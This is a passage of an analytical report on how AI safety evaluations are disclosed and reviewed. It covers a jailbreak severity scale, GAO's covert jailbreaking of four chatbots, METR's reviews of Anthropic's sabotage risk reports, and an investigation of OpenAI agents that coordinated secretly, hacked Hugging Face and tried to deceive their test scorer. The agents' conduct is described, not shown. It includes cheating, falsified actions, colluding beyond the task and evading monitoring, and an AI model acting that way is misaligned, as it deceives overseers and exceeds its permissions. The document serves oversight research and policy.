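Anthropic blamed part of the trouble on the lack of an agreed way to describe how bad a jailbreak is. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, it drafted a Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale that runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is supposed to be several times more serious than the one below. Assessors score a jailbreak on four criteria and add up the scores. If it scores zero on the first criterion, capability gain, they rate it CJS-0 without scoring the rest.

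The table applies the draft to the disputed bypass. The middle column follows from Anthropic's comparison. The last column shows how someone might score the bypass if they think it reached at least a little of what makes Mythos unusual.

| Criterion | If other models can do the same | If the bypass reached some Mythos-level ability |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain: how far it takes attackers beyond existing tools | Zero, so scoring stops | Above zero |
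| Breadth: how many targets or tasks it works on | Not needed | Fairly low, but above zero because it worked on several flaws |
| Ease of weaponisation: how little effort a working attack takes | Not needed | Moderate, since it took little prompting skill but several manual steps |
| Discoverability: how easily attackers can obtain it | Not needed | Zero while trusted parties kept it secret, full marks once public |
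| Rating | CJS-0 | Above CJS-0 |

The scale would therefore have focused the argument on capability gain without settling it. Anthropic could have scored the bypass at zero on 12 June, and officials could have rejected the score because it relied on Anthropic's own test. Barton-Cooper and Gleave welcome the scale but point out that developers grade jailbreaks of their own models and have a reason to understate their severity. They propose letting independent experts hear appeals and publishing statistics on how often a company overrules those experts.

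The rating can also change while the model's behaviour stays the same. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) gives the example of Log4Shell, a software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to find the flaw before then would have scored highly, but it would score zero today because ordinary scanners find the flaw. Amazon's bypass could similarly have been serious a year or two earlier and trivial by June 2026.

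Assessors may raise a rating above the calculated score, for example when a jailbreak exploits a fundamental capability that will take a long time to patch. Moussouris defended Fable 5 partly by arguing that nobody could fix the behaviour without damaging the model. Under the draft scale, that would be a reason to treat the jailbreak as more severe, though she would reply that it wasn't a jailbreak.

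### Whether publication would have shortened the dispute

Publication could hardly have prevented the directive, which came less than a day after Amazon's first reported call. It might have shortened the suspension, but probably not by much. Moussouris had publicly described the technique by 15 June, and reporters had repeated her description, but the controls stayed in place for another 15 days. Anthropic and the government could both examine the full evidence, but even after reviewing it together they didn't publicly agree on what it meant.

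Publishing Amazon's results also couldn't have resolved disagreements that weren't about the test, such as whether a Chinese group had reached Mythos or how serious a jailbreak must be before a government should withdraw a product. Relations between the government and Anthropic were already bad, since the Pentagon had labelled the company a supply-chain risk in February and Anthropic was contesting this in court. Sacks denied that the earlier disputes had anything to do with the order. Senator Mark Warner, who supports closer scrutiny of AI, told CyberScoop that the administration's hostility to Anthropic raised serious questions about its motives. He and Anthropic both wanted a process set out in law, with clear standards for such decisions.

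Publishing the report's results would have helped outside readers more than it would have helped the two sides. Some of the 100 signatories could have run the comparison themselves within days, and reproducing the results on other models would have made their letter more persuasive. A failure to reproduce them would have been just as useful, because it would have supported the administration's position.

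Publishing a jailbreak can let attackers use it before the developer fixes it, but that risk was unusually low here because nobody could use Fable 5 while it was offline. The same method might also have worked on other companies' models, though it would have given attackers almost nothing if Anthropic was right that other models found the same flaws without any bypass. If the administration was right, publishing the method might have shown attackers where to look for other gaps around Mythos. Anyone deciding whether it was safe to publish therefore had to judge the jailbreak's severity before outsiders could help assess it.

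Amazon could have avoided most of this problem by publishing what it tested, which models it compared and how often each succeeded, while keeping the prompts private. Barton-Cooper and Gleave recommend a similar system, in which researchers would report a jailbreak to an independent clearinghouse that would grade it, alert every affected company and the government, and allow publication after an embargo. Software security has had a body of this kind since 1988. After the dispute, Anthropic moved partway towards this by opening a reporting channel for Fable 5 that doesn't require a confidentiality agreement and lets researchers publish once they have agreed the timing with the company. But embargoes in software security traditionally last a few months, and this dispute lasted less than three weeks. Outsiders would have needed at least a summary of the results during the embargo to influence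 the outcome.

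## The GAO's covert test of four chatbots

In November 2026, five months after the Fable 5 directive, another US government body reported that it had jailbroken four popular chatbots in a test and got them to help plan attacks. This was the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the federal government for Congress. This time outsiders could read a 61-page report, but not the exchanges with the chatbots, and the developers disputed how much the results showed.

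### What the investigators did

Senator Maggie Hassan, a Democrat, asked GAO to examine how people could misuse commercially available AI. According to GAO's *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (2026), investigators chose the four most-used chatbots as of April 2026: ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. They randomly assigned two to a scenario about a mass-casualty bombing and two to one about an attack on the electrical grid. Homeland Security News Wire's *A Weak First Lock* (2026) lists the versions as Claude 4, Grok 4, the GPT-5 series and Gemini 3 Flash.

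The investigators tested the chatbots in spring 2026 without telling the companies. Every chatbot's safeguards responded at some point, but the investigators bypassed them with common jailbreak techniques and got a plan from each chatbot in less than 12 hours. GAO cautioned that the time could vary with the topic and the user's experience.

The investigators then checked the plans through research, surveillance and interviews with experts. Cybernews' *Government investigators got four AI chatbots to plan terror attacks in hours* (2026) reports that Kevin Walsh, who directs GAO's technology and cybersecurity audits, said a bomb squad commander had confirmed that one device would detonate. GAO called the plans "largely viable". IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026) explains that GAO was judging whether the information could help someone plan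 an attack, not whether the attack would succeed. The investigators changed some checks for safety and left some instructions untested. They also found mistakes, including inaccurate maps and a proposed date that didn't match any scheduled event.

Readers can use the published results to question one of Walsh's statements. He told Cybernews that the two bombing plans were "free of hallucinations", unlike the grid plans. But in the GAO's results table, only the bombing plans include an exact date, so the wrong date seems to have come from one of them. Walsh may have meant only the technical instructions, and the mistake doesn't affect what the commander confirmed.

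### What GAO published and withheld

| Subject | Published | Withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots | The four names | Which chatbot gave which result |
| Requests | General kinds of jailbreak technique | The prompts and how investigators applied the techniques |
| Plans | The type of attack, and whether the chatbot suggested a place and time | Instructions and other details that someone could copy |
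| Safeguards | Whether each chatbot ever refused, removed information or suspended the account | How often each one did so |

The GAO withheld the prompts and techniques because they could help others repeat the experiments. Walsh told Cybernews there had been "rigorous internal debate" about whether to release the work at all.

GAO labelled the chatbots A to D. The labels discourage readers from ranking companies whose chatbots faced different scenarios, but they also hide differences that would be useful to a regulator, such as which company noticed something was wrong. One company suspended an investigator's account after testing had ended. Two others removed parts of the chat histories, although GAO couldn't tell whether those removals were safety measures or errors.

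### The companies' objections and GAO's answers

According to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026), Anthropic objected that GAO couldn't measure uplift because it had no baseline for what people could do without a chatbot. Uplift trials include a control group to provide that baseline. GAO agreed that a controlled comparison with ordinary internet searches would be useful, but said measuring any speed advantage was outside the investigation's scope.

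GAO's claim about speed makes that answer less convincing. GAO wrote that plans that "could have taken weeks or months were instead completed in hours", as quoted in CBS News' *Senate AI hearings in works after platforms planned U.S. terror attack* (2026). It acknowledged that the details "were not novel" and that many were on the internet, though it thought chatbots could raise ideas that basic research wouldn't readily turn up. The estimate of weeks or months may be right, but GAO didn't time anyone working with a search engine. The investigators got past the safeguards, but that doesn't show whether the chatbots were more useful than a search engine.

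OpenAI's main complaint was that the report didn't consistently distinguish ChatGPT's contributions from those of the investigators, outside research and GAO's own analysis. MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026) reports that GAO pointed to additional information in its methodology and replied that ChatGPT had ultimately provided information someone could use in an attack. But the investigators had also used outside sources and their own experience to assemble the plans, so GAO's reply establishes that ChatGPT contributed something useful, but not how much of the plan depended on it. Choosing a target, for example, would be a much larger contribution than tidying up an investigator's notes.

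GAO conceded more to Anthropic on statistics, agreeing that the tests captured one point in time, involved too few trials for statistical significance and didn't support comparisons between chatbots. It tested each chatbot once, and one success in one attempt is compatible with a true success rate as low as 21% by the Wilson interval. One success is enough to show that a determined person can get past the safeguards, but one trial per chatbot is too few to show how reliably people can do it or which chatbot is safest.

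The companies also said their products had improved since the spring. Tom's Guide's *US senator readies AI safety hearings* (2026) reports that an OpenAI spokesperson told ABC News that GAO had tested "an older version of ChatGPT", and Google made the same point about Gemini. GAO's concession about timing covers this objection, and GAO expects companies to keep refining their safeguards. But the evidence of improvement comes from the companies. Newer models are also generally more capable, so getting past their safeguards could be more useful to an attacker.

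SpaceXAI, which runs Grok, added that GAO had used paid US accounts, which it considers lower-risk than free or foreign ones. It doesn't moderate all accounts the same way, so the results might not apply to all its users. However, an attacker could also pay for an account.

### OpenAI's replay on GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra, a newer model, the requests behind 325 responses and reported that Astra generally refused more often and offered more safe alternatives, according to IBTimes UK. FedScoop reports that OpenAI thought three of the original responses fell short of its policies, and that Astra refused the prompts behind them.

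Walsh described what seem to be the same exchanges. He said one company, which he didn't name, reviewed more than 300 of GAO's prompts and found that about a third got harmless answers, a third were refused and a third were redirected towards something safer. He thought this was "almost showing off their safeguards", but said the investigators still got the information they were after.

OpenAI and Walsh could both be right, because OpenAI graded individual responses while GAO judged the finished plan. Three bad responses out of 325 is under 1%, but a low failure rate is only limited reassurance when someone is willing to send hundreds of requests. The same is true of the 99% figure for Fable 5's new classifier.

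If OpenAI's account is accurate, Astra blocks the requests that got past the older model. This is some evidence of progress, but it doesn't show that GAO would fail if it tried again. An investigator can change approach after a refusal, whereas a replay only repeats the old requests. Three refusals out of three is also a small sample. If OpenAI sent each request once, the upper end of the Wilson interval for how often Astra would answer such requests is 56%.

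More refusals don't necessarily mean better safeguards either. A model that refused everything would handle the three bad cases correctly, but it would also refuse the requests that had originally received harmless answers. A reader would need to know how many responses in each group got better or worse.

Paying customers can use Astra, but they can't repeat OpenAI's replay because they don't have the requests. They also can't compare the old and new responses or check OpenAI's decision that only three broke its policies. It's unclear whether Astra saw the earlier parts of each conversation. This could matter a lot because OpenAI told GAO that its models should refuse when the context suggests illicit intent, even if the same information would be acceptable in another context.

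GAO's report doesn't independently verify the replay, and outside readers have only OpenAI's summary of a comparison that OpenAI designed, ran and graded. Outsiders who doubted Anthropic's explanation of the blackmail test, by contrast, could edit the prompts and run them again.

### How Hassan and the press used the report

The main text of GAO's report describes "feasible information that could assist a malicious actor", but the web page summarising the report refers to "verified, feasible attacks that would cause harm". This is a much stronger claim, since GAO had verified information and had deliberately not tested everything. The page also says the chatbots produced plans "within hours, rather than weeks or months", omitting the report's "could have". Readers who looked only at the summary therefore got a more alarming account.

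Hassan went further, saying that a terrorist could log on and "in less than 12 hours walk away with a concrete playbook" for a deadly attack. This fairly describes what investigators got from two of the chatbots, but GAO designed the other two tests around economic harm. She also assumes that a terrorist would be as quick as GAO's investigators, who could draw on their own experience.

She also said that without action by Congress it was "a question of when – not if" someone would use AI to plan and carry out a major attack. She may be right, but GAO didn't measure how many people would try, how much a chatbot would help them or how often other defences would stop them. Her claim that the threat is "no longer theoretical" has better support, some of it from outside the tests. The Bulgarian news report *Федерални агенти на САЩ са получили помощ от водещите AI чатботове* notes that GAO cited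 reports of AI assisting in two real attacks, in Las Vegas in 2025 and British Columbia in 2026. It also quotes Paul Rosenzweig, a former senior homeland-security official, who found the report worrying but thought nobody should be surprised that people can get past AI safeguards.

Hassan will chair the Senate's homeland-security committee in the new Congress and plans to make AI risks the subject of one of its first hearings. She wants stronger safeguards before release, regular updates, and reporting of illegal activity to the police. She may also seek mandatory pre-release testing. GAO made no recommendations because it was reviewing private products rather than a government agency. It got past safeguards that the companies had already put in place, which gives some support to independent testing. The results don't show whether a mandatory test before release would have found the same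 weaknesses.

News outlets mostly reported the basic facts correctly but differed in how they described the safeguards. ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026) quoted GAO's judgement and mentioned the safeguards in its headline. Hindustan Times' *ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok fail US safety tests* (2026) implied that the test had a pass mark, which it did not. Journalists who wrote that the safeguards had failed were following Walsh, GAO's spokesman, who said they "didn't work", although the report also recorded refusals.

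The caveat about novelty was easier to omit. WFTV's *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* (2026), an Associated Press story, leaves it out. CBS News published a very similar story that includes it in one extra paragraph. Someone who read only the WFTV version could easily think the chatbots had revealed secret information.

FedScoop reported that both grid plans used the same method of attack, but GAO's table lists two different methods. Errors like this were easy to check, but people outside the dispute had no similar way to check who had contributed what to a plan.

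### What GAO could safely release

Most of the objections concern facts that GAO could publish without revealing any prompts or instructions. A few would require new tests.

| Information | Safe to publish? | What it would help settle |
|---|---|---|
| How often each lettered chatbot refused, redirected or answered | Yes, as rounded percentages | How much the safeguards slowed the investigators |
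| Who first supplied each part of a plan | Yes, as labels without the content | OpenAI's objection about sources |
| The investigators' experience, hours and number of requests | Yes, in general terms | Whether a novice could do the same |
| What GAO asked the experts and how they graded the plans | Yes, in summary | What "largely viable" means |
| A comparison with search engines | Yes, as times and grades, once GAO has run it | Anthropic's objection about uplift |
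| A new test of current models | Yes, as counts | The objection about older models, and OpenAI's replay |
| Prompts, transcripts and full plans | No, but each developer could see its own | Anthropic's complaint that it can't verify the findings |

Other testers have published how often chatbots comply. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit, and CNN tested ten named chatbots with requests about violent attacks. Eight assisted in more than half of their responses, according to GMA Network's *'Happy (and safe) shooting!'*. GAO would have to round its figures to keep the companies anonymous. OpenAI's total of 325 responses is already public, so an exact total beside one of the letters could identify ChatGPT.

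Labeling the sources of each plan would be nearly as simple. GAO's table already has rows for the method, location and timing, and GAO could note next to each whether the idea came from the chatbot, the investigator or elsewhere. This would answer much of OpenAI's complaint. It might weaken GAO's case, but would strengthen it if most of the ideas came from the chatbots.

A comparison with search engines would be the most valuable addition, but GAO can't release one because it never ran one. It could give similar investigators the same scenario, let half use a chatbot and the other half only a search engine, and have experts grade the plans without knowing who wrote them. If chatbots really cut the work from weeks to hours, GAO wouldn't need many people. With five in each group, chance alone would make all five chatbot users faster than all five search-engine users only once in 252 trials.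 Detecting a smaller advantage would take a larger trial. Hassan, who requested the original investigation, could ask GAO to run this trial.

To check OpenAI's replay, a body independent of OpenAI would need to rerun GAO's requests on Astra, then have new investigators try their own. It could publish how often each set of requests worked and keep the exchanges private. If the old requests failed but the new ones succeeded, OpenAI would have blocked specific requests without fixing the broader weakness.

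Publishing the prompts would be harder to justify, because they might still work on some models. But Scripps News' *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report* says Anthropic asked GAO for more detail so it could reproduce the results and strengthen its safeguards. GAO could give each company its own transcripts without publishing them, and the Canadian guidance on disclosure already recognises that developers may need details the public shouldn't see.

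## Outside reviewers with access to unpublished evidence

AI developers have begun letting a few outsiders read unpublished evidence in confidence. The outsiders then publish their conclusions, along with as much of their reasoning as the developer allows.

Outside reviewers give the public a second opinion based on far more evidence than the system card contains. They can ask follow-up questions, get mistakes corrected and check whether redactions hide anything important. But few others can repeat their work, so readers have to trust that the reviewers are competent and candid, and that the developer showed them everything that mattered.

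### METR's first review of Anthropic

Anthropic tried this in 2025 with a report on sabotage, meaning harmful actions that a model takes on its own and that contribute to a later catastrophe. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that the risk from the company's deployed models was very low but not fully negligible. Anthropic published it with two reviews, one by its own staff and one by METR.

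According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the reviewers read the unredacted report, a draft of the internal review, samples from Anthropic's alignment tests, and the evidence behind its decision that Claude Opus 4 had not reached a higher threshold for autonomy. Anthropic also completed a checklist of assumptions that METR wanted to rely on, including that the company knew of no particular reason to think its test results were misleading. METR published the checklist but could not publish Anthropic's answers.

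In one of those answers, Anthropic indicated that it had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure matters because a model penalised for writing down bad intentions may learn to stop writing them down without losing them. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked further, found that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. Few other readers could have got the company to investigate by asking the same question.

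The redactions covered how Anthropic filters data and trains models, how its models differ, and the state of its internal research. METR considered them small, clearly marked and justified. Only the redactions about differences between models mattered to its assessment. These included an estimate of how much more computing went into Opus 4 than into an earlier model. At METR's suggestion, Anthropic added a public note that it had shared this estimate. METR could not directly verify the estimate and had to trust Anthropic, so readers were relying on both organizations.

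METR agreed that the risk was low. Its main disagreement was that Opus 4 might be able to do simple misaligned reasoning without writing any of it down, though METR considered this unlikely. An earlier draft of the review listed 6 significant issues and 17 minor ones. The published version listed 3 and 9, mostly because Anthropic had addressed METR's criticisms.

### The 2026 reviews

Anthropic repeated the exercise for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. METR received the unredacted report, including five passages that Anthropic withheld from the public, and asked more than two dozen questions. METR reported that the redacted material had little influence on its conclusions, and that Anthropic could have released some of one passage with little downside.

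In METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers again agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. This time they had two major objections. They thought Anthropic's alignment tests might have missed bad behaviour because the model could tell it was being tested. They also thought the company had offered very little evidence about the limits of what the model could do.

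Anthropic's main evidence on those limits was a survey in which none of 16 employees believed that the model could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. According to the system card, five of the 16 had originally said that this was likely or already possible, but changed their answers after Anthropic followed up with them. METR worried that the follow-up had pressured them. METR could make this criticism, one of its best, without confidential access because the system card was public.

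METR's own tests also helped. While measuring Opus 4.6's time horizon, METR had caught the model cheating in 19 runs, compared with five for Opus 4.5, although it had not checked the two models in exactly the same way. A reviewer with no tests of its own would have depended much more on Anthropic's account of the model's behaviour.

After Anthropic revised its report again, METR (2026) reviewed the new version and dropped two significant issues and six minor ones. METR published both reviews and recommended the first, which let readers see what METR had objected to before Anthropic responded.

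METR dropped three minor issues because of what Anthropic told it in correspondence. It explained why for two of them. For the third, about why the model refused to help with safety research less often than earlier models, readers know only that METR was satisfied. Anthropic also admitted in the correspondence that its experiments on secretly completing harmful side tasks had methodological problems, and that the model was probably worse at this than the company had reported. This made METR slightly less worried about that result but slightly more worried that other experiments contained errors nobody had noticed.

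METR was most critical in May, when it reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report that assessed whether its models could automate research and development in any field, with catastrophic results (METR, 2026). Anthropic had concluded that the risk was very low. METR found that a staff survey provided little evidence for this and that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. Based on the report alone, METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion. It agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests and the lack of public reports that the model had automated any important field. The updated version, *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), takes account of changes that METR expected Anthropic to make, but METR still thought the support was inadequate.

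A reader who learned only that METR agreed with Anthropic would therefore have been right about METR's view of the risk but wrong about its view of the report. METR also relied on public experience for its verdict on sabotage, saying it would have been less confident if Opus 4.6 had not already been in use for weeks without a major incident. Such evidence is available only after a model is released, so it can't help anyone decide whether to release it.

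### Anthropic's power to veto

Because METR was still piloting the process, Anthropic could veto publication of the whole Opus 4.6 review, but it only had METR reword one minor point that revealed too much about the model's training. How a veto affects readers depends on whether they know that a review is under way.

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that a model poses a serious risk, and expects METR to endorse the developer's safety claim for 90% of safe models and 30% of risky ones. A published endorsement lowers the reader's estimate to 8%, and the developer has no reason to veto it. An unfavourable review would raise the estimate to 64%, but the developer can veto its publication. The estimate then stays at about 20% if the reader doesn't know that METR was reviewing anything, though a reader who does know will find a long silence suspicious.

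Anthropic let METR talk publicly about the review while it was under way, which removed much of the advantage of a veto. Reviewers might also soften their criticism to avoid a veto. This would make their endorsements less informative too, and readers would find it hard to detect.

### What the Hugging Face logs showed about motive

Outside investigators who read the agents' logs came to a different conclusion from the usual account of the July 2026 breach, in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face to steal the answers to a hacking test.

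METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the work of two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, who spent six days at OpenAI's offices. With a lot of help from AI, they read about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning. They also had more than 70,000 messages and files that about 1,200 agents had exchanged on a message board the agents weren't supposed to have. About 700 of those agents joined the attack.

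OpenAI had asked each agent to break into a program through one specified flaw and retrieve a hidden string. This was impossible for an estimated 30–40% of the programs in the test. METR judged that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the test was scored.

The best evidence is that the agents already had the answers. Within hours of starting the message board, they had worked out how to produce the correct string for any of their tasks, and one of them confirmed that the method worked, so stealing an answer key would have gained them little. However, they had read the research paper about the test and believed the scorer would also check their transcripts and fail anyone who had got the string the wrong way. OpenAI hadn't set up that check, so they could have got perfect scores by submitting the strings they had.

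The order of events fits this explanation. By 10 July most of the messages were about ways to deceive the scorer, and the attack grew out of that work. It began in earnest the next day. The agents hoped that records of other test runs would contain clues about the scoring. One agent that had assigned work to many others seemed to lose interest when nobody found a connection between Hugging Face's systems and the test. But its transcript ends soon afterwards, so it may instead have stopped running.

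### Other readings of the same logs

METR concluded that the attack "seemed primarily motivated by" understanding the scorer rather than stealing answer keys, which doesn't rule out theft as a lesser motive. The agent that first suggested looking on Hugging Face was seeking a restricted dataset of another model's attempts at similar tasks, which might have contained worked solutions as well as clues about scoring.

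Many agents may also have joined mostly because others asked them to. More than 90% of the agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack took part in it. METR found that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task, but wanted to help their peers and thought the research would be useful. An OpenAI researcher noted that the company had trained agents to collaborate in some cases. An explanation based on the scorer accounts well for the agents that organised the work, but may account less well for those that followed them.

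These explanations have different implications for safety. Copying answers is a familiar kind of cheating, but studying how to fool the scorer is closer to deceiving an overseer. Whenever METR saw agents reason about altering their transcripts, the agents were trying to trick the automated scorer, not people. This is only partly reassuring, because developers also use automated systems to monitor their agents.

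The investigators had good reason to be cautious about the logs. At least 7% of the transcripts contained actions that agents had falsified, although every case METR found was an obvious, small-scale test. METR also had to use GPT-5.6 Sol for much of the reading, and about 5% of the attacking agents were copies of that model. GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and METR couldn't rule out that it had lied.

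The investigators had more success checking whether the data was complete. OpenAI had first given them about 285 transcripts, picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out the limitations of this set, OpenAI supplied a much broader one. They then took 100 random messages from the board and looked for the agents that had written them. They concluded that their transcripts covered the agents responsible for well over 95% of the relevant messages.

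The investigators could not run the unreleased model that made up about 95% of the attackers, because OpenAI had deactivated it. They therefore couldn't do the kind of experiment that outsiders had done with the blackmail test. For example, they couldn't tell new agents exactly how the scorer worked and see whether they still attacked. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants future investigators to be able to run every model involved, interview staff and search the training data for similar incidents.

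### What OpenAI let the investigators publish

OpenAI published a 37-page report on the same day that the outside reviewers published their 91-page report, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The reviewers had not seen OpenAI's report beforehand and did not check its claims. Their agreement with OpenAI also excluded from the review the company's safeguards, its own investigation and its plans for fixing the problem.

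METR's private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI limited the public version to thirty, citing intellectual property, and METR paraphrased others. Readers can examine the quotations and follow the argument, but they can't search the transcripts for passages that contradict it. OpenAI also removed some details of how it trained and used the main model. Those details could help explain the agents' motives, since training may have taught them to care about scorers or to follow one another.

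METR stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where METR's report noted otherwise. This helps readers judge roughly how much the redactions matter without revealing what they cover.

OpenAI's feedback went beyond confidentiality, and METR changed some of its emphasis and tone in response. METR had changed neither its conclusions nor its tone in its 2025 review of Anthropic. METR also admitted that worry about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future had affected its judgement calls during drafting, though it stood by its substantive conclusions. Few reviewers are this frank about the pressures on them, but readers still can't tell which sentences would otherwise have been harsher.

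### Regulators as confidential readers

Laws can give officials a similar role. Developers that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI send the European Commission's AI Office a report on the risks, tests and safeguards for each of their most advanced models. The public gets at most a summary, without commercially sensitive details or anything that would undermine the safeguards. Since August 2026 the Commission has also been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on these models. It can request documents and information, have independent experts test a model, and fine a developer that gives misleading answers.

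The Commission is therefore in a much stronger position than METR, which could only ask Anthropic about its training and rely on it to answer carefully. But METR published its disagreements, and the Commission doesn't have to publish its opinion of the reports it receives. An official who finds a safety claim badly supported may get the developer to fix the problem without the public hearing about it. That could make the model safer without helping outside readers judge it.

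California's SB 53 likewise keeps some risk summaries confidential. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires large developers to publish their safety protocols and report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours. It also sets up an oversight office that will publish annual reports, from which New Yorkers may learn some of the officials' conclusions.

Illinois will require annual audits from 2028. An audit is closer to what METR does, and its value to the public will depend on similar details, such as whether the auditor can question staff and publish criticism. Developers now release new models every few weeks, so a yearly audit would miss many releases and would be better suited to reviewing the company as a whole. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) argues that regular assessments of a company are more promising than assessments of a single model at release,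 at least for risks from misaligned AI.

### Levels of access

The EU's code requires developers to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access but doesn't define "appropriate" in practical terms. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes three levels of access.

| Level | Access to the model | Information about it | When it might be suitable |
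|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box: send requests and read the outputs | Minimal | A minor update or a low-risk model |
| AL2 | Grey-box: also see some of the model's internal data, such as the probabilities behind its words | Substantial | A significant jump in capability |
| AL3 | White-box: full access to the model's internals, including the ability to train it further | Comprehensive | A step change in capability, or a release decision that depends on the results |

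Charnock and colleagues consider how much time evaluators have. UK AISI and Apollo Research had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5, while some assessments last more than 20 working days. More access should help evaluators find dangerous abilities they would otherwise miss and avoid false alarms. But it also increases the risk of leaks and takes up developers' staff time. Charnock and colleagues think developers can manage both problems with controlled interfaces, confidentiality agreements and a staff member to coordinate the work.

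The access levels would make vague claims such as "we gave outsiders access" much easier to interpret. But they combine model access, information and time, which don't always go together. The Hugging Face investigators had over a thousand full transcripts but couldn't send the main model any requests, so they had less access to that model than AL1 provides and far more information. Developers would be clearer if they reported the three separately.

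### Whether the US or the UK tests first

*OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) cites a Politico report that the White House had asked the two companies not to share their latest models with UK AISI until US authorities had tested them. The models were Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, all launched on 22 September 2026. Politico relied on unnamed sources, and neither company had replied to Kelly's request for confirmation when the article appeared.

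A senior US official told Politico that "they're American companies" and that this was the policy for every new frontier model. On this account, the US government was asking to test the models first and hadn't ruled out British testing later. It has an obvious interest in learning first what a powerful American model can do, especially if the model could help someone attack American networks.

But a later test can be much less useful to outside readers. Once a model is public, the results can't affect the decision to release it. If UK AISI has to use the public version, the safeguards may also hide what the model can do, as Charnock and colleagues point out. A delay could therefore leave the next system card without evidence like the institute's partial progress towards jailbreaking Fable 5.

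When two governments test a model, each can also catch the other's mistakes. If only US officials see a model before release, the public depends on what they choose to publish. During the Fable 5 dispute, readers learned CAISI's opinion of the safeguards from Anthropic's paraphrase.

### Whether chosen reviewers are independent

In every METR review described here, the developer agreed to give METR access, helped decide what METR could see and had some control over what METR published. One reader, commenting on the web version of the Hugging Face report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, objected that OpenAI had demanded "extremely restrictive terms" and then taken full credit for an independent investigation. The reader wanted investigators to have access and editorial freedom like those of the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, and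 thought the law should require this after serious incidents.

Reviewers' dependence on companies for access is probably a bigger problem than money. METR took no payment from OpenAI for the investigation, which it describes as its standard policy, but it accepted roughly $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models. Refusing payment doesn't remove METR's dependence on companies for future invitations. The two sabotage reviews don't mention payment.

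METR's record is the best evidence against the objection. It told readers that Anthropic's argument about automated research was inadequate and that Anthropic had miscounted a survey. It also disclosed the terms it worked under, including the unflattering ones. A reviewer that only wanted to please developers would probably not have made those criticisms or disclosed those terms.

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI also gave METR more direct access to non-public information and more editorial independence for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) than it had in earlier projects. METR concluded that AI agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run without people's knowledge or permission. It thought they couldn't yet hide a large one from an active investigation. Two months after METR published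 the report, hundreds of OpenAI's agents were secretly coordinating. OpenAI had started those agents itself, so this wasn't quite what METR had described, but it suggests that the warning was reasonable.

The terms haven't improved steadily, since OpenAI had broad powers to redact the August report. Compulsory access would solve more of the problem, but staff who must talk to an investigator may volunteer less information than those who chose to. METR got some of its most useful information from people who were willing to look again at their own answers. A law could require access after serious incidents and leave routine reviews voluntary.

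Routine reviews would still depend on someone requesting them. Zvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, notes that the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee Anthropic, could have requested an outside review of the company's August 2026 risk report but had not. The trust may have had good reasons, but a company that can choose when to invite reviewers can avoid a critical verdict without using a veto.

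## Experiments on readers given the same evidence

People who disagree about an AI evaluation have often seen different evidence. METR's reviewers read transcripts that the public couldn't, and many people who followed the blackmail test in the news never learned the conditions attached to the 84% figure. This makes it hard to tell how much of a dispute comes from differences in the evidence and how much from differences between readers. Experimenters can separate the two by giving everyone the same evidence. Most such experiments come from psychology, economics and neuroscience, so applying them to a specialist or regulator reading a system card takes some judgement.

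### Many teams with one dataset

Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues (2018), in *Many analysts, one data set*, gave the same data to 29 teams, with 61 researchers in total, and asked them whether football referees are more likely to give red cards to dark-skinned players than to light-skinned players. The teams' estimated odds ratios ranged from 0.89, meaning dark-skinned players had slightly lower odds of a red card, to 2.93, meaning their odds were nearly three times as high. The median was 1.31.

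Twenty teams found a statistically significant effect and nine didn't. Two teams picked at random would have had a 44% chance of disagreeing on whether the effect was statistically significant.

Neither the analysts' expertise, their prior beliefs, nor the peer-rated quality of their analyses readily explained the spread in their results. Silberzahn and colleagues concluded that such variation may be hard to avoid, even among experts with honest intentions.

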